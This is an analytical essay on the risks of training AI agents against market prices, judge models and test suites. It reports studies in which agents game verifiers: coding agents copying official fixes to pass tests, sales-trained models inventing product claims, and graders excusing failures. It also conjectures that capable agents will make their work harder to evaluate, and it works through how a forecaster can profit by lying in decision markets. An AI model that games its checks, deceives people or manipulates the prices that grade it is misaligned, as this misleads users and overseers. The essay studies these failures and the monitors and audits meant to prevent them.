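*Trade-R1* scored each stock pick after ten trading days. Da and colleagues' estimates, added together, imply that an agent picking stocks with a one-standard-deviation jump in searches would gain about 0.34% over that period, but have only about 0.07% left after a year. A ten-day reward therefore includes nearly all of the rise and none of the later fall.

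An extra 0.34% is small compared with ordinary luck. If luck shifts a ten-day return by 5 percentage points, the developer needs about 900 independent trades before the effect reaches two standard errors. Nobody would notice the effect in a single contest, but a training run with thousands of trades could reinforce it. GRPO wouldn't remove it, because two answers to the same day's news can pick stocks that differ in popularity.

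Trading costs could wipe out the profit from this pattern. Small companies' shares are relatively expensive to trade, and a round trip that costs more than 0.34% leaves no profit to reinforce. An agent limited to very large companies, like those in Alpha Arena's stock contests, probably has little to gain from it. The numbers are also nearly 20 years old and come from a market in which most of the attention came from people.

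Lengthening the reward period to a year would include the reversal, but it would also add a year's luck to each score and slow training. A developer could instead subtract the return of stocks with similar jumps in search volume, as with the correction for beta, though this needs a good measure of attention.

### Forecasting before the crowd arrives

In forecasting, the price should improve as more traders arrive. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared ten models with the price at five points in the life of 150 Kalshi markets. Each market had at least $5,000 in total trading, and the median was $35,000. The models could search the web for pages from before the forecast date but did not see the price. Their measure was

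skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

so a positive number means the model was more accurate than the price.

| Share of the market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models that beat the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.085 | 4 of 10 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | 1 of 10 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | 0 of 10 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | 0 of 10 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 | 0 of 10 |

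The last row exaggerates the change, because dividing by a very small market error makes a small shortfall look large. If the market's Brier score were 0.20 at the start and 0.02 on the last day, Claude's lead at the start would be 0.033 and its deficit at the end only 0.017.

Lee and colleagues suggest thin early trading as one explanation for the pattern, but they did not isolate its effect. Prices also become more accurate because the event gets closer and traders may have newer information than a web search returns. Newer models may outperform the price for longer.

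The models also did better when traders were undecided. Seven of the ten beat the price when it was between 40 and 60 cents, and none did when it was below 10 or above 90. Claude beat the price in 81% of the 68 cases where it differed from an undecided market by more than 20 points, but in only 20% of the 81 cases where it differed that much from a near-consensus. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and one market can supply up to five cases, so the evidence is weaker than these counts suggest.

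In a market's first days, a price reward would push a good forecaster toward worse forecasts. The price is much more accurate near the end, but by then the answer is often obvious and the agent has little to learn from it. Levy chose Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions, which avoids many stale prices but trains the agent on questions a crowd has already studied. A user is more likely to need help with an obscure question, for which no good price exists.

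A developer also cannot assume that an agent with a search tool is better informed than a thin market. Search improved every model's overall score in *TimeSeek*, but on political questions GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market price when it worked without search (−0.005) and fell far behind when it used search (−0.484). A developer could use the price as the target in well-traded markets and wait for the outcome in others, but would have to test the cutoff for each kind of question.

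### A rush of agents into one token

Memecoins are crypto tokens that usually have no business or income behind them, so their price depends mostly on other buyers' interest. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded 12 memecoins with users' real money. Users could set preferences, such as how often to trade and how much to risk, but only the agents chose what to buy. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model.

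On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 cases in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes.

These results do not identify a single cause of the crowding. The agents shared a model and most of their instructions, and they had only 12 tokens to choose from, so some crowding was likely. The crowding was also incomplete, since 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents were trading the same token in the opposite direction. Differences in users' settings and holdings were enough to lead agents running the same model to take opposite sides.

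An agent that buys at the start of such a rush can sell to later buyers at a profit if the price rises by more than the fees, which took about 4.6% of a round trip. Training on that profit would teach the agent to predict what other agents are about to notice, with little regard for the token's merits.

Barton and colleagues summarize a separate test that gives cleaner evidence that something other than merit affects the choice. The test rotated token names across the same market statistics, taken from real trading situations, using 383 names and 18,560 model calls. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, but their written explanations cited the market data, so a judge that read only those explanations would have found nothing wrong.

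The position of a sentence in the agents' instructions can matter as much as a name. Before the event, Barton and colleagues moved a warning about trading fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, without changing the wording or the market data. The share of reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. A price set by such agents therefore depends partly on how their instructions are arranged.

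### Training on approval: *Moloch's Bargain*

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the clearest test of a sales reward. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to sell products, win votes and attract readers. They used real Amazon product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 of each for testing.

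The audience was simulated. For each product, the model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 customers played by GPT-4o mini, each with its own biography, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou used two training methods:

- **Winners only:** the model trains on the pitch that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it.
- **Text feedback:** the model also learns to predict the customers' comments.

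Neither method is GRPO, but both make winning text more likely. Afterwards GPT-4o checked each message against its source for false or misleading claims. The win rates below are against the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement:

| Task and model | Win rate, winners only | Win rate, text feedback | False or misleading before training | After, winners only | After, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
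| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as a harm, rose from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's campaign messages and from 23.0% to 24.5–25.0% of Llama's. Social-media posts that encouraged unsafe behavior became slightly more common for both models.

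The additions were often small and specific, and the models made them even though they had instructions to stay truthful throughout. The untrained model left out a watch case's material. After training with text feedback, it praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", which was not in the product description. When a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, the trained model wrote 80 in its post.

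The abstract makes the trade-off look more exact than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained on winners only and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. Training on winners only raised sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7%, while training with text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%. The election figures likewise combine Llama's votes with Qwen's disinformation. Matching the figures correctly doesn't change the direction of the result.

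The percentages are also relative to low starting rates, so a 14.0% rise in Llama's misleading pitches means about three more per 1,024. If the messages are independent, the only text-feedback changes in the table that exceed two standard errors are the near tripling of Qwen's false posts and the fall in Llama's. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, since harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm that El and Zou measured.

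A repeat of the training used an audience described by age, income and education instead of by biographies. Populism and misleading sales claims rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the kind of harm and on the audience.

### What the simulated customers were buying

Both pitches in each comparison described the same product, so the reward depended entirely on presentation and not on the product's quality. The customers saw the pitches but not the original description, so a false claim about silicone did not reduce the model's reward.

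Yet lying explains little of the success. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by 0.32 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. The automatic check missed some cases, but it would have to miss most of them to change this conclusion. The models mainly learned to write more appealing text, and some false details came with it.

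In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), people also said the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy. That is close to the result with simulated customers and unlikely to be chance. But these people were only stating a preference, and didn't spend money or live with the product. El and Zou point out that real users could use outside knowledge to penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the problem.

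Follow-up work mostly tests related questions and does not repeat this experiment. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing business agents as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The agents had not been trained on sales, and the rate was unrelated to the models' capability. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns of the risk of training agents to maximize financial returns.

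Other results suggest that deception often doesn't help agents win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts deceived by default. Giving GPT-5 explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in its bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its win rate.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) came closest to the kind of training described here. Fifty steps of GRPO produced no statistically clear change in behavior, but that is a very short run compared with the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Training aimed at honesty made the model lie less often, so the drift El and Zou found is not inevitable.

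### When the traders are AI models

Pooling estimates helps only as far as traders make different mistakes, and Begin and colleagues measured how alike the mistakes of language-model traders are. If N traders have errors of equal size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent traders. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of about 0.70 in which questions they got wrong, so they were worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4 independent traders.

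Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here, however large N becomes. Begin and colleagues' markets of 5 to 40 agents were right on 66.0% to 69.6% of questions, while one agent working alone was right on 70.2%.

They trace much of the similarity to preference optimization, in which developers train a model on the answers that people or judge models prefer. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. At 70 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 while accuracy improved from 67.9% to 78.1%. Preference optimization can therefore improve each trader while reducing the benefit of combining their judgments in a market.

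Mixing two model families, Llama and Qwen2.5, lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. All the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they would on current events. The formula also treats a market as a plain average, although richer traders have more influence on the price.

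*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in trading decisions. The study gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response that followed the gap between price and value. The remaining behavior was more alike among more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. This finding rests on only 21 pairs of models, with each model appearing in six of them. Averaging any number of these models could remove only about half of the variance, so they too were equivalent to about two independent traders.

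Correlation does no harm when the shared view is right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models that received an estimate of the asset's true value. The price stayed closer to that value as more models replaced random traders. With only models trading, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 to $2.10 for an asset worth $90 to $120. However, the experiment tested whether the models would use a good estimate they were given, not whether they could find one themselves.

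Every agent then received eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When only models traded, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as when everyone traded at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so part of the result may come from agents following that instruction. Real news is rarely so unanimous, but agents that search the web for the same event may well read the same few articles.

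More capable models don't necessarily produce a better price either. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), no group of language-model traders fully reached the price that competition should produce, and the smallest model came closest. A price above the competitive level therefore isn't enough to show that such agents are colluding.

As AI models make up more of a market, a price reward increasingly trains an agent to agree with other models. An independent trader is then far more useful than another copy of the same agent. Going from 10 to 1,000 copies of Begin and colleagues' agent adds about 0.06 to the effective number of traders, while one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the agent's could add 1. But a market weights people by the money they stake, so that person's knowledge may barely affect the price.

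## What keeps a verifier from distorting the task

An agent can exploit test suites, judge models and rubrics, just as it can exploit market prices. A mathematical result explains why a score that prevents this is so hard to design.

### Why safe proxies are rare

A designer might accept a score that leaves some things out, as long as raising it never makes the agent's work worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy with this property unhackable. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, meaning a complete rule for how the agent acts. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

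J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less (1 versus 2).

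Even the first proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. For example, a policy of cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 and is worth 0.6. A policy of cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.5, although it is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally true in environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. The available policies must also include an "open set", which is roughly a policy and every slight change to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The result still holds when considering only policies that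 score close to the maximum, because those also contain an open set.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. A developer who ranks five finished agents is therefore in a better position than one who trains an agent by many small adjustments. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, and it may not be profit. A language model in training fits neither case exactly, because it picks words with probabilities but has far too few adjustable parameters to reach every combination of those probabilities.

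A hackable proxy can also work well in practice, because a single pair of misranked policies is enough to make it hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes a definition based on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The theorem is best read as a reason to limit how hard training optimizes a score, or to check the results some other way, since no amount of care in writing the score will keep it safe under unlimited optimization.

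Simulated markets have the same problem even when the reward is right, because a simulator only approximates how prices respond to orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, a simulator that doesn't rank policies exactly as the real market does will reverse the order of some pair, unless it ranks them all equally. The exception for finite lists offers no general guarantee here. However, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the agent plans that keeps any such mistake below a chosen size.

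### What a stronger reward crowds out

The theorem shows that harmful changes exist, and an older economic model explains why an agent would make them. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed workers who divide their effort between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure. In a simplified version, a worker puts effort e₁ into a measured task and e₂ into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost of

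½(e₁² + e₂²) + 0.5·e₁·e₂

The last term makes each task more tiring when the worker is also busy with the other. The employer pays w for each unit of e₁. The worker gets nothing for e₂ but cares about it anyway, as if it paid 0.5 per unit. For w between 0.25 and 1, the worker does best by choosing

e₁ = (w − 0.25) / 0.75

e₂ = (0.5 − 0.5w) / 0.75

Suppose the employer values the result at e₁ + 3·e₂:

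| Reward w | Measured effort e₁ | Unmeasured effort e₂ | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the reward from 0.5 to 1 triples the measured effort, e₁, and reduces the unmeasured effort to zero. The employer is worse off even before paying the higher wage. The employer would have done best to offer no reward for e₁.

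For an AI agent that runs a vending machine, e₁ could be its effort to raise the bank balance and e₂ its honesty with suppliers. An agent doesn't get tired, but a false price quote raises the balance at the direct expense of honesty. The worker's private concern for e₂ corresponds to the habits the agent brings from earlier training. The model predicts that a stronger profit reward will erode those habits.

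The model also shows when a strong reward is harmless. If the two efforts don't compete, so that the last cost term disappears, the worker chooses e₁ = w and e₂ = 0.5, and raising w doesn't change the effort on the unmeasured task. If they do compete, the employer can reward both. With w = 1 and an extra payment of 0.5 per unit of e₂, e₁ falls from 1 to 0.67, but e₂ rises from 0 to 0.67 and the employer's value rises from 1 to 2.67. A process check such as *Trade-R1*'s gate is an attempt to reward e₂. But if the judge can measure only how careful the reasoning looks, the reward creates a third task, looking careful, which competes with the other two.

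Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI training. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. They also assume that the agent acts as if it gave each dimension this weight:

- measured dimension: λ·r + (1 − λ)·w
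- unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)·w

Here w is how much the owner values the dimension, r is its weight in the score, and λ is the share of the agent's behavior that the score drives. The paper uses this to prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the owner would choose, whichever training method the developer uses.

Suppose the owner values profit and honesty equally (w = 1 for both), the score gives profit a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 0, and λ is 0.6. The agent's weights are then 1 for profit and 0.4 for honesty. If quality grows with the square root of effort, honesty gets 14% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%, but the owner's total value falls by only 8%. The proof shows that some loss is inevitable, but not that it is large. It also compares the agent with an ideal division of the same effort, so it doesn't show that training makes an agent worse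 than it was before.

A second proof concerns tools. Each tool an agent can use adds a quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent may misuse the output of one as input to the other. With T tools, of which a share α of the pairs interact, there are at least

T + α · T(T − 1)/2

qualities. If half the pairs interact, 5 tools produce 10 qualities and 20 tools produce 115. A developer who writes two checks per tool covers all 10 in the first case but only 40 of the 115 in the second. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks toward zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

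A less convincing argument is that a single overall score can't solve this problem because it carries only one number. One number would be enough if it fell by the right amount whenever the agent neglected something the owner values. Profit sometimes works this way, since a shopkeeper who neglects stock, prices or customers will usually earn less. But profit doesn't reflect things the owner values that never affect the account balance, such as honesty in an email to a supplier who would never discover a lie.

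Wang and Huang label the last part of the paper as conjecture. They suspect that beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. Near that level, a more capable agent could serve its owner worse. Their proof is incomplete and needs an assumption that they call plausible but not undeniable. In a thin market, that level may already be very low. The small neural network that learned to push up a simulated stock price was altering the measure that graded it, and it needed money and gullible traders more than intelligence to do so.

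### When the price chooses the action

Manipulation becomes even cheaper when somebody uses the price to make a decision. In 1999 Hanson proposed the decision market, in which an organization runs one prediction market for each action it might take and uses the prices to choose. Nobody can observe what a rejected action would have done, so the organizer voids all bets on it and returns the money.

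Suppose a company will fund whichever of two projects, A or B, has the higher market price. A is priced at 75 cents and would succeed 80% of the time. B is priced at 50 cents and would succeed only 10% of the time. The last trader knows both true chances and earns the improvement they make in the logarithmic score (the LMSR market with b = 1).

An honest trader moves A to 80% and B to 10%. The company funds A, the bets on B are void, and the trader's expected profit is

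0.8 · log(0.80/0.75) + 0.2 · log(0.20/0.25) ≈ 0.007

The trader can instead push A down to 5% and correct B to 10%. The company then funds B. The bets on A are void, so the false price costs nothing, and the expected profit is

0.1 · log(0.10/0.50) + 0.9 · log(0.90/0.50) ≈ 0.37

The trader earns more than 50 times as much by lying as by being honest, and the lie cuts the company's chance of success from 80% to 10%. B's price was the most wrong, so correcting it earns the most, but the trader can collect only if the company chooses B. That is enough motive to lie, even if the trader has no outside reason to favor B. In an ordinary market a manipulator loses money on average, but this market refunds the cost of the manipulation.

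Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give a milder example using a quadratic score. The market estimates a 2/3 chance of profit for solar energy and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports honestly, the company invests in wind, where the expert has nothing to correct and so earns nothing. If the expert instead claims that wind can't succeed, the company invests in solar and the expert earns 2/9 on average.

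Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the organizer always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule, the economists' usual remedy, gives traders the incentive for honesty that an ordinary prediction market provides. Brown and McCormick's *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still lists manipulation through dishonest forecasts among the obstacles to using markets for real decisions. Learning programs can find this manipulation by trial and error, as some agents did in the simulated decision markets of *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) when the rule was to pick the best forecast every time.

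The manipulator in the example has to trade last. Anyone who later restored A from 5% to 80% would expect to earn 1.9, five times what the manipulator hoped to gain. Closing the market at a random moment would therefore make the lie riskier, though a fast trading agent could still repeat it whenever a rival corrected the price.

The same incentive can arise without a market. Suppose an agent forecasts how likely A and B are to succeed, the user tries the option with the higher forecast, and the developer rewards the agent using the Brier score of its forecast for that option. An accurate forecast has an expected loss of 0.16 on A and 0.09 on B, because B's failure is easier to predict. The agent therefore scores better if it talks the user out of A. So an outcome reward is safe for forecasts that nobody acts on, but can fail for advice.

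Chen and colleagues repair the market by making the choice partly random. The company gives every action some chance of selection and divides each trader's score by the probability of the action it selected. If the company picks A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, an honest trader expects

0.95 · (0.007/0.95) + 0.05 · (0.37/0.05) ≈ 0.38

The probabilities cancel, so the trader gains nothing by influencing them. Pushing A down to 5% would now lose the trader 1.9 on average. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market is strictly proper only if every action has a nonzero chance of being chosen, so some randomness is unavoidable. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't have to know the exact chances as long as they trust that none is zero.

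The repair has two drawbacks, and reducing one increases the other. The company must sometimes fund the project it expects to fail, which lowers its overall chance of success from 80% to 76.5%. Reducing the chance of picking B to 1% raises the success rate to 79.3%, but scores on B are divided by that chance, so each is multiplied by 100. In a market with b = 100, the trader who corrected B would collect about $5,900 if B failed and owe about $16,000 if it succeeded. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) gives these volatile payments and large worst-case losses as the reason to look for a substitute, and suggests forecasting a proxy so that the organizer can always choose the best action. A company would also have to honor the random draw when it picked a project everyone knew to be poor, which few managers would do.

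If there is only one expert, Chen and colleagues offer a simpler solution, in which the company asks for a recommendation and pays according to how the chosen project turns out. An expert who gets $10 if the project succeeds expects $8 for recommending A and $1 for recommending B. This method requires no randomness, but it doesn't combine the knowledge of several experts or give the company an estimate of how likely success is.

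Secrecy can also help when there are several forecasters. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) studies people who report at the same time without seeing each other's reports. None of them can be sure which decision the combined reports will produce. Under some technical conditions, this uncertainty replaces the random draw, so the organizer can follow a fixed rule and still reward honesty. The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs and doesn't know the others' reports. Several copies of one model could probably predict each other's reports, which would weaken the protection.

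### Four verifiers for coding agents

All of these models hold the verifier fixed while the agent adapts to it. *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026 by Alibaba's Qwen team, starts from the opposite premise, that the verifier has to change along with the agent. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) judges a verifier by three properties:

- **Scalability:** whether it can produce scores cheaply enough for training.
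- **Faithfulness:** how much of what the user wants the score reflects.
- **Robustness:** whether the score stays accurate when the agent is trying to raise it.

Most verifiers have only two of three properties: low cost, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness to exploitation. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover only part of what a user wants. Judge models are cheap and can consider much more, but a strong agent can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool but too slow and expensive. A market price is cheap, but its faithfulness and robustness depend on who is trading and with how much money.

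The first of the paper's four verifiers is a set of software tests for bug repairs. Some agents passed by looking up the official repair online. These lookups appeared in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. So the Qwen team added a monitor that checks the full record of each attempt, including commands, files opened and websites visited, and reduces the reward for suspicious steps. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews a sample of attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

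The results below are averages over three coding benchmarks. The first row is the sum of the other two:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed using a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests than the unmonitored one but solved 1.5 times as many problems legitimately. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have kept the wrong model. During the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while the share of legitimate solutions dropped sharply late in training. Similarly, a trading agent's profit might grow after it learns to manipulate the market.

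The fall to 0.6% may overstate the improvement, because the monitor that penalized shortcuts in training also counted them afterwards. A shortcut missing from its list would count as a legitimate solution. The gain in legitimate solutions is stronger evidence of improvement, but people would have to read a sample of them to confirm it.

The second verifier grades web pages. The original judge read the code and looked at screenshots. It gave higher scores to longer code, so the agent learned to write longer code. Its replacement plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, has a program carry them out in a real browser, and grades what happens. With this judge, code length stayed stable and scores on new tasks were higher. The agent can still aim for the judge's approval, but it now has to produce a page that works when someone uses it.

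The third verifier is the user. The team collected 125,528 working sessions between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users mostly move on to the next request. Training on these labels produced a 28.1% success rate on an internal set of software problems, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

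This is the closest of the four to a sales reward, and it went much better than the sales training in *Moloch's Bargain*. An engineer who runs the code soon learns whether it works, while the simulated shoppers saw only the pitch. The engineers' sessions were also already recorded, so the model couldn't adapt to them. The team chose not to train a reward model on this feedback and optimize against it, because a stronger agent would tend to exploit the difference between the reward model and what users want.

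The fourth verifier is an agent that grades whole software projects by writing and running its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, fixed bugs before grading, or made excuses for failures. After four rounds of clearer instructions, the grader picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9% after the first. A fifth round with more detailed rules lowered that to 59.6%. At best, its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with those from the projects' original tests. That is good enough for filtering training examples, but an agent trained directly on such a score could exploit its many errors.

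From these experiences, the team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve. Their experiments don't fully support this, because they compare a regularly updated monitor with no monitor and so don't show how long a fixed one would have stayed effective. A proof checker is also an exception, since it can remain useful however capable the agent becomes, provided the theorem is stated correctly and the checker has no bugs. Wang and Huang likewise allow that formal verification might cover every dimension of quality, but most of what a market grades has no such complete specification.

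*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that training research and coding agents often stalls because developers can't verify what an agent did, even when the agent is capable enough. The survey separates two requirements, that the score reflect what the agent executed and that the agent's evidence be real. For a trading agent, the developer would check exchange records instead of the agent's own summary of its trades, and look up the articles the agent cites.

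### Verifiers as institutions

Updating a single verifier still leaves the agent with only one to fool. A developer can also design the verifier as an institution with several fallible members that check each other, as people in a legal system do. The agent then has to pass checks with different weaknesses, and it has legitimate ways to object.

An agent's objection matters most when the task is impossible. If the developer forgot to include a necessary file, cheating is the only way to earn a reward, and training will reinforce it. *The Verification Horizon* found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. The developer could let an agent stop and submit evidence that the task is faulty, along with its estimate of the probability that a separate judge will agree. The developer would then score that estimate with a proper scoring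 rule.

If appeals are scored with the Brier score, an agent that gives its appeal a 70% chance of success has an expected loss of 0.21, while an agent that doesn't appeal loses nothing. Agents would soon stop appealing. To prevent this, the developer has to plant some faulty tasks and penalize agents that fail to report them.

Audits that catch fewer shortcuts need larger penalties to deter them. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average and an undetected shortcut earns 1. If the developer audits a random 5% of attempts and an audit catches 80% of shortcuts, the agent gets caught on 4% of its shortcuts. To make shortcuts less profitable than honest work, the penalty on top of losing the reward has to be more than nine times the full reward. If the developer audited half of all attempts, taking the reward away would be enough to make shortcuts no more profitable than honest work.

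Ordinary GRPO would undermine a large penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 of 16 answers earn the same reward and one is penalized, the penalized answer's advantage is −3.9 whether the penalty is 9 or 900. A developer who relies on rare audits with heavy penalties should therefore remove the division. Developers who train forecasting models on outcomes already have reason to do so.

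After the agent finishes, the developer can ask it to list any shortcuts it took and reward it for an accurate list, separately from its reward for the task. If the two rewards were combined, the agent could learn to take small shortcuts just to have something to report. Comparing the list with the verifier's findings shows which shortcuts the agent left out and which the verifier missed. The developer adds each confirmed shortcut to an archive that later verifiers can search.

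These arrangements make cheating harder but can't establish what counts as cheating. Someone still has to check the highest judge, and a hierarchy of similar language models may agree on the same mistake. If ten copies of a model count as about 1.4 independent traders, ten copies acting as judges may not count as many more independent judges. The design also rests largely on argument, and no experiment has tested all its parts together.

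One advantage of market-graded tasks is that some of them eventually settle. A developer can use prices or judges for quick scores during training, then check those scores against outcomes that no participant controlled. The first judges to replace would be those whose approved forecasts or plans later failed unusually often. For tasks that never settle, people have to do the final audits.

### Matching conditions to failures

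No single safeguard prevents every way a market score can fail, and some safeguards are hard to combine. A profit reward requires the agent to trade, so the developer can't keep it out of the market that determines its score. The best available substitute is to cap its orders at a small fraction of the market's depth and value its holdings at the price it could sell them for. Renewing the verifier also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. A developer can solve that by keeping a separate, unchanged test for comparison and never training on it or using it to choose between versions.

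The evidence for these safeguards also varies in strength. Field experiments and market data support keeping the agent out of the grading market, and long backtests support testing across regimes. The case for sealed forecasts rests mainly on proofs, and the case for renewing the verifier rests mostly on one company's experience with coding agents.

| Condition | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
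|---|---|---|
| The agent can't trade in the market that grades it or influence the events it forecasts | It moves the price or causes the outcome that sets its score | In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, 75% of a price push remained after a week; Dai and colleagues found traders moving Bitcoin's price to win bets |
| Forecasts stay sealed until all are in | It copies rivals, or shades its forecast to steer a decision | *Foresight Arena* uses sealed forecasts but has no live results yet; *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* proves that they can make honesty optimal, under strict assumptions |
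| The market is deep and active | Small orders distort the price, or the price is out of date | The LMSR formula makes the cost of a push proportional to depth; recently active markets corrected more of Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes |
| Tests cover several regimes | It profits from habits that suit only one kind of market | Li, Kim and colleagues' trading agents fell behind buying and holding over 20 years; Qwen won Alpha Arena's first season and lost about 40% in the next |
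| A separate process check examines evidence and conduct | Training reinforces lucky guesses, invented reasons or cheating | *Trade-R1*'s gate nearly eliminated invented claims without raising profit; the monitor in *The Verification Horizon* cut passes by known shortcuts from 28.6% to 0.6% |
| Audits use data and checks that play no part in training | It memorizes the test or learns to satisfy the usual judge | Everesteer's randomly chosen validation days inflated scores in 26 of 28 runs; later days with a gap largely removed the problem |
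| The developer renews the verifier as the agent improves | It finds shortcuts that the old verifier misses | *The Verification Horizon* reports success with an updated monitor, but no comparison with a fixed one |
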